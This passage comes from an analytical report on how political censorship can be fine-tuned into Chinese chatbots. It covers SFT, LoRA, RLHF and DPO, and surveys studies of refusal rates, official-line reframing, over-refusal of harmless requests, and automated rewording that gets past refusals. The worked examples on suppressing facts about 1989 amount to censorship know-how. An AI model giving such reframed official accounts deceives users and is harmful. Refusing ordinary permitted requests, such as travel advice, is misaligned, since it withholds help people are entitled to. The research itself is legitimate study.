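The last row matters most because the refusal was a single fixed sentence that anybody could have typed, so a censor doesn't need an already censored model to supply the answers. Training on that sentence also worked better than training on 30 of R1's own answers, probably because one fixed sentence is easier to learn than a style of propaganda.

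Qwen2.5 is a Chinese model that Alibaba may already have given some political training, so the ten examples may have strengthened an existing tendency. The Llama comparison doesn't have this problem, but it involved 800,000 examples, including answers from a developer whose models were already censored. The best test would be to fine-tune a Llama model on ten or thirty handwritten refusals. Given both results, it is hard to see why that would fail.

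Earlier work is consistent with this. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues added a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, when fine-tuning Meta's first LLaMA models, and harmful answers became much rarer. That year, the researcher David Rozado spent less than $300 on computing to fine-tune an OpenAI model on roughly 5,000 examples. The resulting model, RightWingGPT, gave conservative answers on tests of political orientation.

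The 2025 results suggest that these numbers were higher than a narrow task requires. One reason may be that newer models have already learned to refuse dangerous requests, so the censor only has to extend that behaviour to another subject. Taiwan is only one subject, and changing a model's opinions across all of politics is a bigger task. The Chinese standard recommends at least 600 examples in total for the three plainly political risks, which would allow ten examples on each of 60 subjects.

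As the researchers in the Taiwan experiment added more examples, the model also censored more questions in ten sensitive categories that the examples didn't cover. *R1dacted* treats this as an unwanted side effect, but a Chinese censor would probably welcome it, because the model would censor some questions about Tibet without needing examples on that topic.

The model kept its general abilities. On a set of 500 maths problems, it scored 84.6% with no censored examples and between 80.0% and 82.8% with them. The drop didn't grow as the researchers added more censored examples, so chance may explain much of it. On graduate-level science questions, the scores stayed level or rose slightly. But the model also began to skip its reasoning on some unrelated science questions, which a company selling a reasoning model would notice. The company could probably fix this by adding reasoning to the censored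 examples, but that reasoning might include the forbidden facts.

### Undoing the training

Perplexity's attempt to remove R1's censorship gives some idea of how hard that training is to undo. The company identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 on about 40,000 prompts to make R1 1776. *R1dacted* found no censored answers from R1 1776 on the paper's 10,030 prompts. Perplexity also applied this work to the distilled Llama model, and reports that the model's censorship score fell from 80.53 to 0.2 with almost no change in maths and reasoning performance.

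But when Rager and colleagues ran that Llama version with its weights rounded to eight bits, which saves memory, it again refused to explain what happened in Tiananmen Square. Perplexity's retraining had apparently suppressed the refusals without removing what produced them. The company had been serving the rounded version to customers and had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Perplexity used about 130 prompts per topic to remove censorship, many more than the Taiwan experiment needed to install it. That doesn't prove that removal is harder, since Perplexity worked on a far larger model, wanted informative answers in several languages, and may have used more data than it needed. Casademunt and colleagues removed much of the censorship from Qwen3 by training it on honest answers about unrelated subjects.

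### Questions that the examples don't cover

The 98.5% refusal rate comes from 200 test questions drawn from the same collection as the training examples. It shows that a model can extend a refusal from ten questions about Taiwan to similar ones, but not what happens when a user deliberately disguises the question.

R1 had far more training than that small model, but its censorship still had gaps. When *R1dacted* translated its 10,030 English prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, the general fine-tuning examples were mostly in Chinese and English, so this is roughly what one would expect if censorship is strongest in the languages of the examples.

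The task mattered even more. The researchers asked R1 to summarise or translate the 1,965 deleted articles and saw no sign of censorship. Presumably DeepSeek's training examples were mostly direct questions, which a request to summarise an article didn't resemble. The company could add summaries to its training set, but it would also have to anticipate other kinds of request, such as film scripts, crossword clues and letters. R1 had also gone through reinforcement learning, so these gaps can't be attributed to SFT alone.

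Coverage by subject was better. R1 was tested on 30 new questions in each of the 96 categories, and it censored over 90% of the questions in 86 categories. The lowest rate, 67%, was for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation campaign of 1958 to 1962, which led to a catastrophic famine.

Qiu and colleagues found larger gaps in the censorship. R1 showed no detectable suppression on environmental or technology topics, including some incidents that Chinese social media had censored. However, their measure looked for answers that omitted every keyword in the question, so it would miss a patriotic paragraph about the government's fight against smog. *R1dacted* counted such paragraphs as censorship and found a rate of 73% in a category that included smog. Some subjects that appear uncensored in one study may therefore have a different kind of approved answer.

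### Refusing too much

A model trained on ten refusals about Taiwan may learn to refuse anything that mentions Taiwan. The researchers didn't test their model on harmless questions, such as ones about Taipei's night markets or the height of the island's mountains, so the 98.5% could include many unnecessary refusals. A model that refuses too broadly could exceed the Chinese standard's limit on refusals.

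Bianchi and colleagues found this problem in 2023. Their models trained on the most safety examples refused harmless questions that looked dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The usual remedy is to add contrasting examples. For every refusal about the 1989 shootings, the company includes a normal answer about Tiananmen Square's opening hours or architecture, and perhaps an approved paragraph about China in the 1980s. This is still SFT, but the company has to write more examples and decide how to classify borderline questions, such as why the square has so many security cameras.

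Approved answers avoid the refusal limit, which may be why R1 gave them much more often than refusals. They are harder to get right, because the model has to produce a suitable official line on subjects it has seen no examples of. It also has to keep to that line when a user asks a follow-up question. Nearly all of DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples had only one question and answer, and *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this may limit the model in longer conversations.

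### Keeping up with events

Fine-tuning is slower than updating a word list, even though the training itself may take only a few hours. When a minister disappears from public view, somebody first has to learn the official line, which may not exist yet. Then employees have to write examples, train the model, and retest it on old subjects, because new training can weaken what the model learned before.

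LoRA shortens the last step because the added matrices for an 8-billion-parameter model fit in a file of about 84 megabytes, which a company can replace on its servers without changing the main model. It could also use one file for users in China and another, or none, for customers abroad. Before publishing the model for download, the company would have to merge the file into the weights, since otherwise anyone could remove the censorship by deleting the file.

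## How well does the censorship of deployed models work?

Chinese chatbots withhold far more about Chinese politics than American ones do. But they still let a lot of sensitive material through, and they refuse many requests that a careful censor would allow.

### Refusals, short answers and errors

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Since a model's answers vary, they generally asked each model each question 100 times.

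When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. ChatGLM came out before the Interim Measures took effect, so the new rules may explain why the other Chinese models refused more. But ChatGLM also had academic origins, and its developers may have had other priorities.

The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals. Pan and Xu labeled answers that missed the key facts entirely "completely inaccurate". DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models. The lowest rate among the Chinese models was 8.3%, so not all of them did worse than the American ones.

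It is hard to tell which of these errors are censorship. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. This does not read like propaganda and may be a hallucination. An answer about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng looks more deliberate. The model's answer was that no official information in China showed him to be an activist, and that everyone should obey the law.

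Weaker technology or different training text could also produce gaps between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu checked this with 30 of their less sensitive questions and found a considerably smaller gap in refusals. The Chinese models also refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between countries. Training text therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the study is observational and can't prove that regulation caused the rest.

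These figures mostly come from early models. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, and three of the four Chinese models date from that year. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in *InfoOps Bench*. They asked the models, in English, to write social media posts about 50 harmless political claims and 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests.

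DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the post for 96% of the harmless requests but only 18% of the critical ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell from 96% to 41%. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, fell from 88% to 24%, partly because Moonshot's server blocked more than a quarter of the critical requests. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also fell, by 14 to 18 points, so a small drop doesn't show political censorship.

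Both 18% and 41% are far too high for a censor who wants silence on these subjects. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote 92% of the critical posts. The Interim Measures don't cover services for people outside China, so Z.ai may see no reason to restrict what its model writes in English.

### The same request in different countries

A model with a high refusal rate could just be cautious about everything. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the specific features that make a model refuse by giving ten models requests that matched closely except for the feature they were testing.

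In each request, an ordinary citizen asks for help with something lawful and peaceful. The setting is China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The citizen supports or opposes a government policy, and wants to write about it alone or to organise other people, for instance in a petition or a strike. With 18 policy topics, this gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 18 = 216 requests. One request asks for an opinion piece opposing the government's protest zones in Zhengzhou and Qingdao. The matching foreign request changes only the cities, to Lisbon and Porto, and the government, to Portugal's.

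The table shows how often the four main Chinese models refused in English.

| Model | Requests about China | Requests about a foreign country | Effect of organising others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |
| Average | 86.1% | 24.0% | +27.1 points |

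The country named in a request had the largest effect on refusals. The models refused 28.5% of requests about invented places, close to the rate for foreign countries, so mentioning China raised the refusal rate. Kimi, for example, outlined a petition campaign for a Canadian city, but when the request named Chinese cities instead, it refused and pointed to official channels.

The average refusal rate rose from 32.6% to 59.7% when a request involved organising other people. China's human censors seem to have used a similar rule on social media. In 2013, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that they often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could lead to collective action. The chatbots applied the rule even to the government's supporters, refusing 23.6% of requests to write in favour of a policy and 53.7% of requests to organise people in favour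 of it.

But companies varied widely around that average. Organising made no real difference to DeepSeek's refusals. It refused about nine in ten requests about China and one in nine about foreign countries. Doubao refused almost all requests about China and most of those about foreign countries. The rules evidently leave companies a lot of room to decide what to refuse.

American models also refused more requests about China (22.9%) than about foreign democracies (0%). They refused only 0.5% of requests for help writing an opinion, so nearly all their refusals concerned organising. They may be cautious because a protest organiser in China risks arrest.

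Comparisons between countries are much less reliable without matched requests. Liu and colleagues also tested the models on 58 harmful political requests and 58 harmful requests on other subjects. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger on the political requests. But when they relabelled the eight models as Chinese or American in every possible way, about a quarter of the arrangements gave a difference at least as large. The difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

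These refusal rates are compatible with Ozerov's finding that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse political questions, because the tests used different kinds of prompts. A chatbot can answer a question about human rights with the official line, but it can't do that when a user wants help with a petition against the government.

### Criticism that the models could have allowed

The Chinese models refused 42% of requests for criticism that did not involve organising anyone. A third of all such requests concerned China. Even if the models refused all of these, they must also have refused about one in eight requests to criticise foreign or invented governments, and a Chinese regulator has no obvious reason to forbid that criticism.

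The models were able to make a finer distinction. Liu and colleagues showed them the same requests in Chinese and asked them only to classify whether each would mobilise people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi labelled the writing requests as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. Doubao refused to classify most requests about organising in China, so the test can't show what Doubao recognises.

DeepSeek still refused 35% of the requests it had itself labelled non-mobilising. The figure was 18% for Qwen and 8% for Kimi. These numbers are provisional because they combine labels in Chinese with refusals in English.

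Most of the models can distinguish an opinion piece from a petition drive, so a company could probably allow more criticism by adding examples of permitted criticism to its fine-tuning data. If the models couldn't make this distinction, the company would need a better model or classifier to censor more precisely.

Companies may tolerate unnecessary refusals because these usually do them little harm, while a forbidden answer can bring a penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation, but also that models may have extended caution learned from other dangerous requests to political ones, or that state media in the training data may have contributed. Their experiment can't separate these causes.

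Some refusals are plainly mistakes. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. The official limit on refusals gives companies a reason to fix such cases, but only if the test includes them.

### Deflection and reframing

Chinese models deflect political questions much more often in Chinese than in English. Liu and colleagues found that heavily qualified or only partly helpful replies made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. They counted replies that only pointed to official channels as refusals, so neither figure includes them.

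An audit that counts only refusals misses much of the censorship in Chinese. The gap in Chinese between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was 18 points when Liu and colleagues counted only refusals, and 32 points when they included partly helpful replies. Both are well below the English gap of 62 points. Whether a request involved organising others had almost the same effect in both languages.

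Reframing is even harder to count. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that accept both pictures and text. The share of answers that promoted the official account rose from 4.8% in the oldest model to 33.0% in the newest, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. In one answer, a model described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade". A keyword search caught 73% of refusals but less than 5% of these reframed answers.

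The true rates are probably higher, because the AI judges found fewer than half of the cases that a majority of human experts identified, though the experts also disagreed a lot among themselves. But some of the increase may not come from a change in censorship. The newest model's typical answer was about four times as long as the oldest model's, which left more room for an official phrase. Newer models may also recognise the subjects of more pictures, which they must do before they can give the official account.

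Researchers disagree about how much the language of the question matters. All nine models that Yang and colleagues tested reframed more often in Chinese (16% overall) than in English (6%). But the Reporters Without Borders tests in *Controlling information in the age of AI* gave nearly identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found that several Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese. DeepSeek's chat model acknowledged Taiwan's self-government, without using Beijing's terms, in five of ten answers in Chinese and one of ten in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, suspects deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners, but ten questions is a very small sample. The Chinese questions were also in Traditional characters, so DeepSeek may have adapted its answers to a reader who was probably Taiwanese.

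Russian chatbots seem to rely more on stock refusals. Noels and colleagues asked chatbots about political figures in six languages. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused especially often in Russian and about people born in Russia, sometimes in identical words. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the former US president, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the subject and linked to a search page.

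Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, so frequent refusals about domestic politicians aren't unique to chatbots from authoritarian states.

Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to describe Chinese figures but often left out facts that at least 80% of the models mentioned. The evidence that it did so deliberately is weak, because enough models agreed about crimes to make this comparison for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, and Wenxiaoyan's answers were generally short.

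### When users reword a request

Liu and colleagues tested how robust the models' refusals were with a separate set of 144 requests for help with authoritarian schemes such as coups and election manipulation. When a model refused, a program reworded the request up to 64 times. The Chinese models eventually complied with 74.5% of the requests they had first refused in English and 65.9% of those they had first refused in Chinese.

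Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were strict and robust. Only 8.3% of Claude's refusals in English and 15.6% of Gemini's gave way. But 63.6% of refusals by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave way, so the weakness isn't specific to Chinese models. Gemini counts as strict here because it seldom complied fully, but it openly refused only 21% of the 58 harmful political requests in the earlier comparison.

Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary. An ordinary user would probably succeed less often than the program, because few people would try 64 wordings. The requests also concern ways to seize or abuse power, so the results don't directly measure how well a model hides the history of 1989. *R1dacted* gives more direct evidence that political censorship has weaknesses, because DeepSeek-R1 showed no sign of censorship when it summarised and translated deleted Chinese articles.

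The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of any training technique. Claude and Gemini differ from the Chinese models in training data, architecture, filters and alignment methods, and any of these could explain their robustness.

### Does a state need robust censorship?

A state may not care much if a determined user can get around a refusal. Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers behind the 2013 study, argues in *Censored*, her book on Chinese internet control, that incomplete censorship serves the government better than a perfect barrier would. She compares it to a tax, because people can still get the information but have to spend more time, money or effort to do so.

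Roberts calls this method friction. Governments can also use fear, by threatening punishment, or flooding, by publishing distracting material. Roberts told Asia Experts Forum in *Molly Roberts on Censored* that fear has serious drawbacks. A threat can deter people only if they know what the government forbids, and they resent being threatened. A government that frightens everyone into silence also stops hearing about grievances it might want to address.

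Friction avoids much of this because most people are busy and not very interested in politics. According to New Books Network's *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"*, small demands on their time and money are enough to deter most of them. A chatbot that refuses a direct question but answers after several rewordings adds this kind of friction, as Liu and colleagues point out.

The value of robustness therefore depends on how many users persist. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot about 1989, and it refuses 95% of them, the official pass mark. Some of those it refuses keep rewording the question and succeed 74.5% of the time, as often as the program that Liu and colleagues used. The company can either raise the first refusal rate to 99% or make the chatbot as robust as Claude, so that persistent users succeed only 8.3% of the time. The table shows how many of the 1,000 people get an answer.

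| Chatbot | If 2% of users persist | If 10% of users persist |
|---|---|---|
| Present version | 64 | 121 |
| Refuses 99% at first | 25 | 84 |
| As robust as Claude | 52 | 58 |

Once about 6% of users persist, a censor gains more from robustness than from simple improvements to the first answer. Nobody has measured how many users persist, and the success rates come from requests about subjects like coups, so the exact threshold isn't reliable. But if few users persist, improving the first answer helps more.

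The type of answer a chatbot gives first also matters. Users who notice blatant censorship are willing to work around it, while subtler methods are more effective because fewer people notice them, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary of Roberts's book. An open refusal might therefore turn a casual user into a persistent one. A fluent official account gives the user less reason to ask again, so it may be more valuable to a censor than a refusal that nobody can get around. Yang and colleagues worry about this effect, but they tested models and did not study how users react.

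However, rewording a question takes only a few seconds, while getting around a national firewall requires finding and installing special software, so friction may deter chatbot users much less. The few who persist may include the journalists and organisers whom the state most wants to stop. Any of them can send a screenshot of the chatbot's answer to thousands of people, although Chinese platforms can delete it.

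Companies may also need more robust censorship than the state does, because one embarrassing answer could get them into trouble even if hardly anyone saw it.

The friction argument is weakest for models with published weights. One engineer can retrain the model to remove the restrictions and share the result, and then nobody else has to reword questions. Perplexity did this with R1. Even without retraining, a copy hosted abroad may behave differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers diverged from those of a group of mostly Western models, but answers from the copy on Amazon's cloud service did not.

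That result is surprising, given the heavy censorship that *R1dacted* found in a downloaded copy of R1. Perhaps Amazon's software made the model reason before answering. If so, a foreign host could remove much of the censorship by accident.

Altered copies are less of a problem for the Chinese government within China. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, and a company that offered an uncensored one to the Chinese public would break the rules. Most people would still use an approved chatbot. But Liu and colleagues note that restrictions in the weights can also reach users in other countries. If the government wanted to keep that influence, it would need restrictions that survive retraining by outsiders, and R1's did not.

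## Does preference optimization add anything?

If a censor fine-tunes a model on approved answers, the model may refuse harmless questions, and users can often get past a refusal by rewording the question. Preference optimization, which trains the model on comparisons between answers, might reduce both problems.

### The reward model and the penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a model already trained with SFT. When annotators compare two of its answers to the Tiananmen question, a censor would have them prefer "the army restored order" to "the army fired on the protesters".

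The developer then trains a reward model, which gives a score $r(x, y)$ to an answer $y$ to question $x$. If $y_w$ is the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one, the scores predict the annotator's choice as follows:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the reward model scores two answers 2 and −1, the difference of 3 means it predicts that the annotator will pick the first answer 95% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The model can then score answers that no annotator has read.

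In the second stage, the chatbot writes answers to many questions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With no other constraint, the chatbot would drift towards any text that the reward model happens to overrate, such as one patriotic paragraph in reply to everything. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

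Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. KL measures how much their probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives an honest account of 1989, which scores −1, 90% of the time and the official account, which scores 2, 10% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of the official account rise by a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$, so the model gives it 69% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it does so 98% of the time.

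This also explains why SFT comes first. If the starting model almost never writes the official account, making that account 20 times as likely does little. In practice, reinforcement learning can strengthen an answer only if the model sometimes produces it.

### One step of direct preference optimization

RLHF is cumbersome because the developer has to train a second model and keep generating new answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids both by using the ideal solution in reverse. If a model is already ideal for some reward, that reward must equal $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the question. The shared term cancels when we compare two answers, which leaves this loss for each pair:

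$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose the approved and disapproved answers differ only in the word after "the army". As in the earlier example, the model initially gives "restored" a 1% chance and "fired" a 40% chance. Let $\beta$ be 0.1. Before training, the model is identical to the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693.

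A language model gives each possible word a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If we adjust those scores directly, a DPO step raises the score of "restored" and lowers the score of "fired" by the same amount. If that amount is 1, we multiply the probability of "restored" by $e$, divide the probability of "fired" by $e$, and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. "Restored" rises from 1% to 3.6%, and "fired" falls from 40% to 19%. The score of "restored" minus the score of "fired" has increased by 2, so the loss is now −log σ(0.1 × 2) = 0.598.

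An SFT step of the same size raises the score of "restored" by 0.99 and lowers every other word's score in proportion to its probability, so "fired" drops by 0.40. The table shows the results of both methods over six steps if each of the remaining words is rare.

| Next word | Start | One SFT step | One DPO step | Six SFT steps | Six DPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "restored" | 1% | 3% | 4% | 64% | 66% |
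| "fired" | 40% | 30% | 19% | 6% | 0.2% |
| All others | 59% | 67% | 77% | 31% | 34% |

The two methods teach the approved word at about the same speed, but DPO almost eliminates the disapproved one, which is an advantage for a censor. However, this comparison doesn't specifically target other words such as "shot" and "killed". In a real model, related words share many weights, so training against "fired" may also make "shot" less likely. If it doesn't, the censor needs more preference pairs to suppress those words.

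DPO also has a weakness that SFT lacks. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' likelihoods, so it can fall even when the approved answer becomes less likely, as long as the disapproved answer's likelihood drops by a larger factor. The model may then write something that nobody approved. Some versions of DPO add the SFT loss on the approved answer to prevent this.

### What comparisons can teach

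Comparisons can teach the model when not to refuse, as well as what to avoid. For example, an annotator can rank the opening hours above a refusal when a user asks when Tiananmen Square opens, but rank a refusal above a number when the user asks about the 1989 death toll.

Tone may matter even more to a censor. Few employees can write an official account of 1989 that sounds relaxed and informative, but many could read two drafts and pick the one that sounds less like a press release.

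Another advantage of reinforcement learning is that the model trains on its own drafts. If it tends to give the official line and then mention the shootings in the fourth paragraph, the reward model can penalise that pattern. SFT trains the model only on good answers, so developers may not notice the pattern until testing.

A company can get some of these benefits without preference optimization. It can have a model write twenty drafts, ask an employee to pick the best, and use that draft as an SFT example. The employee still compares drafts, but the training is plain SFT. The training doesn't use the rejected drafts, though, and the company has to repeat the process as the model's mistakes change.

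### Tests of SFT against preference methods

The following studies train models to refuse harmful requests, such as how to steal a wallet, and most also check whether the models still answer harmless ones. None of them measures political censorship. Their results may carry over to refusing questions about Taiwan, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a model can learn to give a convincing official account, which is now the more common form of censorship in Chinese models.

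SFT leaves little room for improvement on plain requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making refusals about 5% of the training examples is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Any advantage of preference optimization should therefore show up mainly on disguised requests and harmless ones.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the most closely matched test in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They gave a small Qwen model light SFT, then trained copies of it with more SFT, a version of DPO, or reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and similar amounts of compute for each. For reinforcement learning, a moderation tool scored the answers to harmful prompts and a general reward model scored the answers to harmless ones. Kim and colleagues also varied the share of harmful prompts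 from 10% to 90%.

The copies trained with reinforcement learning offered the best combinations of resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. They also became stricter as the share of harmful prompts rose, whereas the SFT and DPO copies barely changed. A censor could adjust that share to set how cautious a chatbot is.

In one of the attacks, another model keeps rewording a request until it succeeds, much as a persistent user would. When the reasoning was properly formatted, as it nearly always was, the model trained with reinforcement learning resisted this attack 94% of the time, compared with 73% for SFT.

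Part of that gap may come from a poor teacher, since the SFT copies learned from answers written by DeepSeek-R1. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei et al., 2025) cites a test in which R1 complied with all 50 harmful prompts. SFT would have a better chance if a censor checked every answer before it was used for training.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse. When Kim and colleagues rewarded a model only for safe answers to harmful prompts, it stopped reasoning and refused harmless questions too. A censor who rewarded only political caution would probably get the same result.

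*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared the methods on two larger models. The table shows their scores on AIR-Bench, a set of harmful requests based on regulations and company policies. A higher score means more refusals. STAR-1, R2D-R1 and SafeChain are public sets of safety examples.

| Further training | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.40 |
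| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Preference method on R2D-R1 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT alone is not enough for robust safety. But SFT on STAR-1 gained 0.33 points on the first model, compared with 0.40 for reinforcement learning, and 0.11 points on the second, compared with 0.18. The choice of examples mattered much more than the choice of method, since SFT on SafeChain made both models slightly or considerably worse. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept or improved most of their scores on maths and science questions, so they hadn't begun to refuse everything. But the study didn't test harmless requests that look dangerous, and the models may have refused more of those.

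*Over-refusal.* The largest effect of DPO on harmless questions comes from an experiment in Hausa, a West African language. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on 3,000 corrected translations of safety examples. The model wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts after SFT and 11.0% after DPO.

But the language quality of its Hausa refusals fell from 0.238 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both DPO figures are close to those of the original model, which wrongly refused 9.6% of harmless prompts and scored 0.021 for quality. DPO may therefore have undone much of the SFT instead of teaching the model when to refuse. Every version, including the original, refused all the harmful prompts, so the test can't show whether DPO kept anything useful. One might also expect this fall in quality from a loss that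 measures only the gap between two answers.

A developer can reduce over-refusal within SFT instead. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found that a model trained to refuse a harmful request also learns to associate refusal with its harmless parts. If the request is for help making a fake testimonial video, the model may start refusing to help with videos. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request, then trained the model to answer what remained.

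A Llama model trained on 248 of these examples refused 1% of ordinary maths problems, compared with 96% when trained on about 22,000 general examples. But with the targeted examples, attacks on one set of harmful requests succeeded 8% of the time instead of 1.4%, and the model still refused more than half of the harmless questions in two harder tests. A censor could use the same method by turning "How many people did the army kill in Tiananmen Square?" into "How many people can fit in Tiananmen Square?"

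DPO can weaken the censorship a model learned earlier if the preference pairs are about something else. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers applied DPO to two versions of a model, using people's general preferences between chatbot answers. The two versions then refused 9.1 and 6.8 percentage points fewer harmful requests than they had after SFT. A company that uses DPO to make its chatbot more pleasant would therefore want to include some political pairs. More pairs aren't always better, though. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that DPO on 5,406 selected pairs worked better than DPO on the larger original set.

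These results suggest that reinforcement learning with a well-designed reward can make refusals more robust and more precise. The case for DPO is weaker, since it sometimes did no better than SFT. Neither method would cost a Chinese chatbot company much. Kim and colleagues trained each of their small models in five to ten hours on four graphics cards and released their code. Jia and colleagues used a free training library and a public reward model.

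### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

The nearest real case is DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that Huawei and Zhejiang University released in September 2025. DeepSeek apparently had no part in it. The project's own description, Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, divides the work into four stages:

1. The team built a set of safety examples in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". The examples include safety reasoning as well as safe replies.
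2. It trained the model on safety data under supervision.
3. It used reinforcement learning, "through RLHF and other methods".
4. It tested the model's safety and general performance.

Huawei reported the results on its WeChat account. According to The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*, the company used 1,000 of its own Ascend chips and said the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" against common harmful requests, including politically sensitive ones. When users disguised a request with role play, an invented scenario or coded text, the success rate fell to 40%. The overall success rate was 83%, which Huawei said was 8 to 15 percentage points higher than rivals, including the original R1. General performance fell by less than 1%.

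These figures pool politics with toxic speech and incitement to crime, so the model could do better or worse on politics alone. *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) counts 14 types of threat. The overall figure also depends on the mix of requests. If it is an average of 100% on ordinary requests and 40% on disguised ones, about 28% of the test requests were disguised. With equal numbers of each, the same model would score 70%.

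The contribution of reinforcement learning can't be separated from that of SFT, because the project's description has no results for Huawei's model after the second stage and before the third. Separating them is harder still because Huawei started from R1, on which DeepSeek had already used both methods.

Other versions of R1 show how far SFT alone can go. Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, made a separate model also called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. They trained it with SFT on about 50,000 examples, some about safety and some meant to preserve its reasoning. They tested it on a Chinese benchmark with 31 risk categories, the same number as in the national standard.

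The full-size model's accuracy rose by 28 percentage points on multiple-choice questions about "violation of values", and by 72 points in the category of inciting separatism. These questions test whether a model recognises forbidden content, which is easier than avoiding it in an answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked risky questions directly, the average refusal rate across the seven models in the R1 family rose only from 60.5% to 68.9%.

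RealSafe also used SFT alone, on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. It reports that the model became significantly more robust to malicious requests, especially attempts to trick it out of its restrictions, and kept its original abilities. So SFT can apparently help with disguised requests too, but this general description doesn't show whether it could match Huawei's 40%.

The near-100% rate on ordinary requests matters most for approval, and the earlier experiment with refusals about Taiwan suggests that SFT alone can come close to it. Huawei's 40% matters only to a censor who cares about users who disguise their questions.

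### Where the generic tools came from

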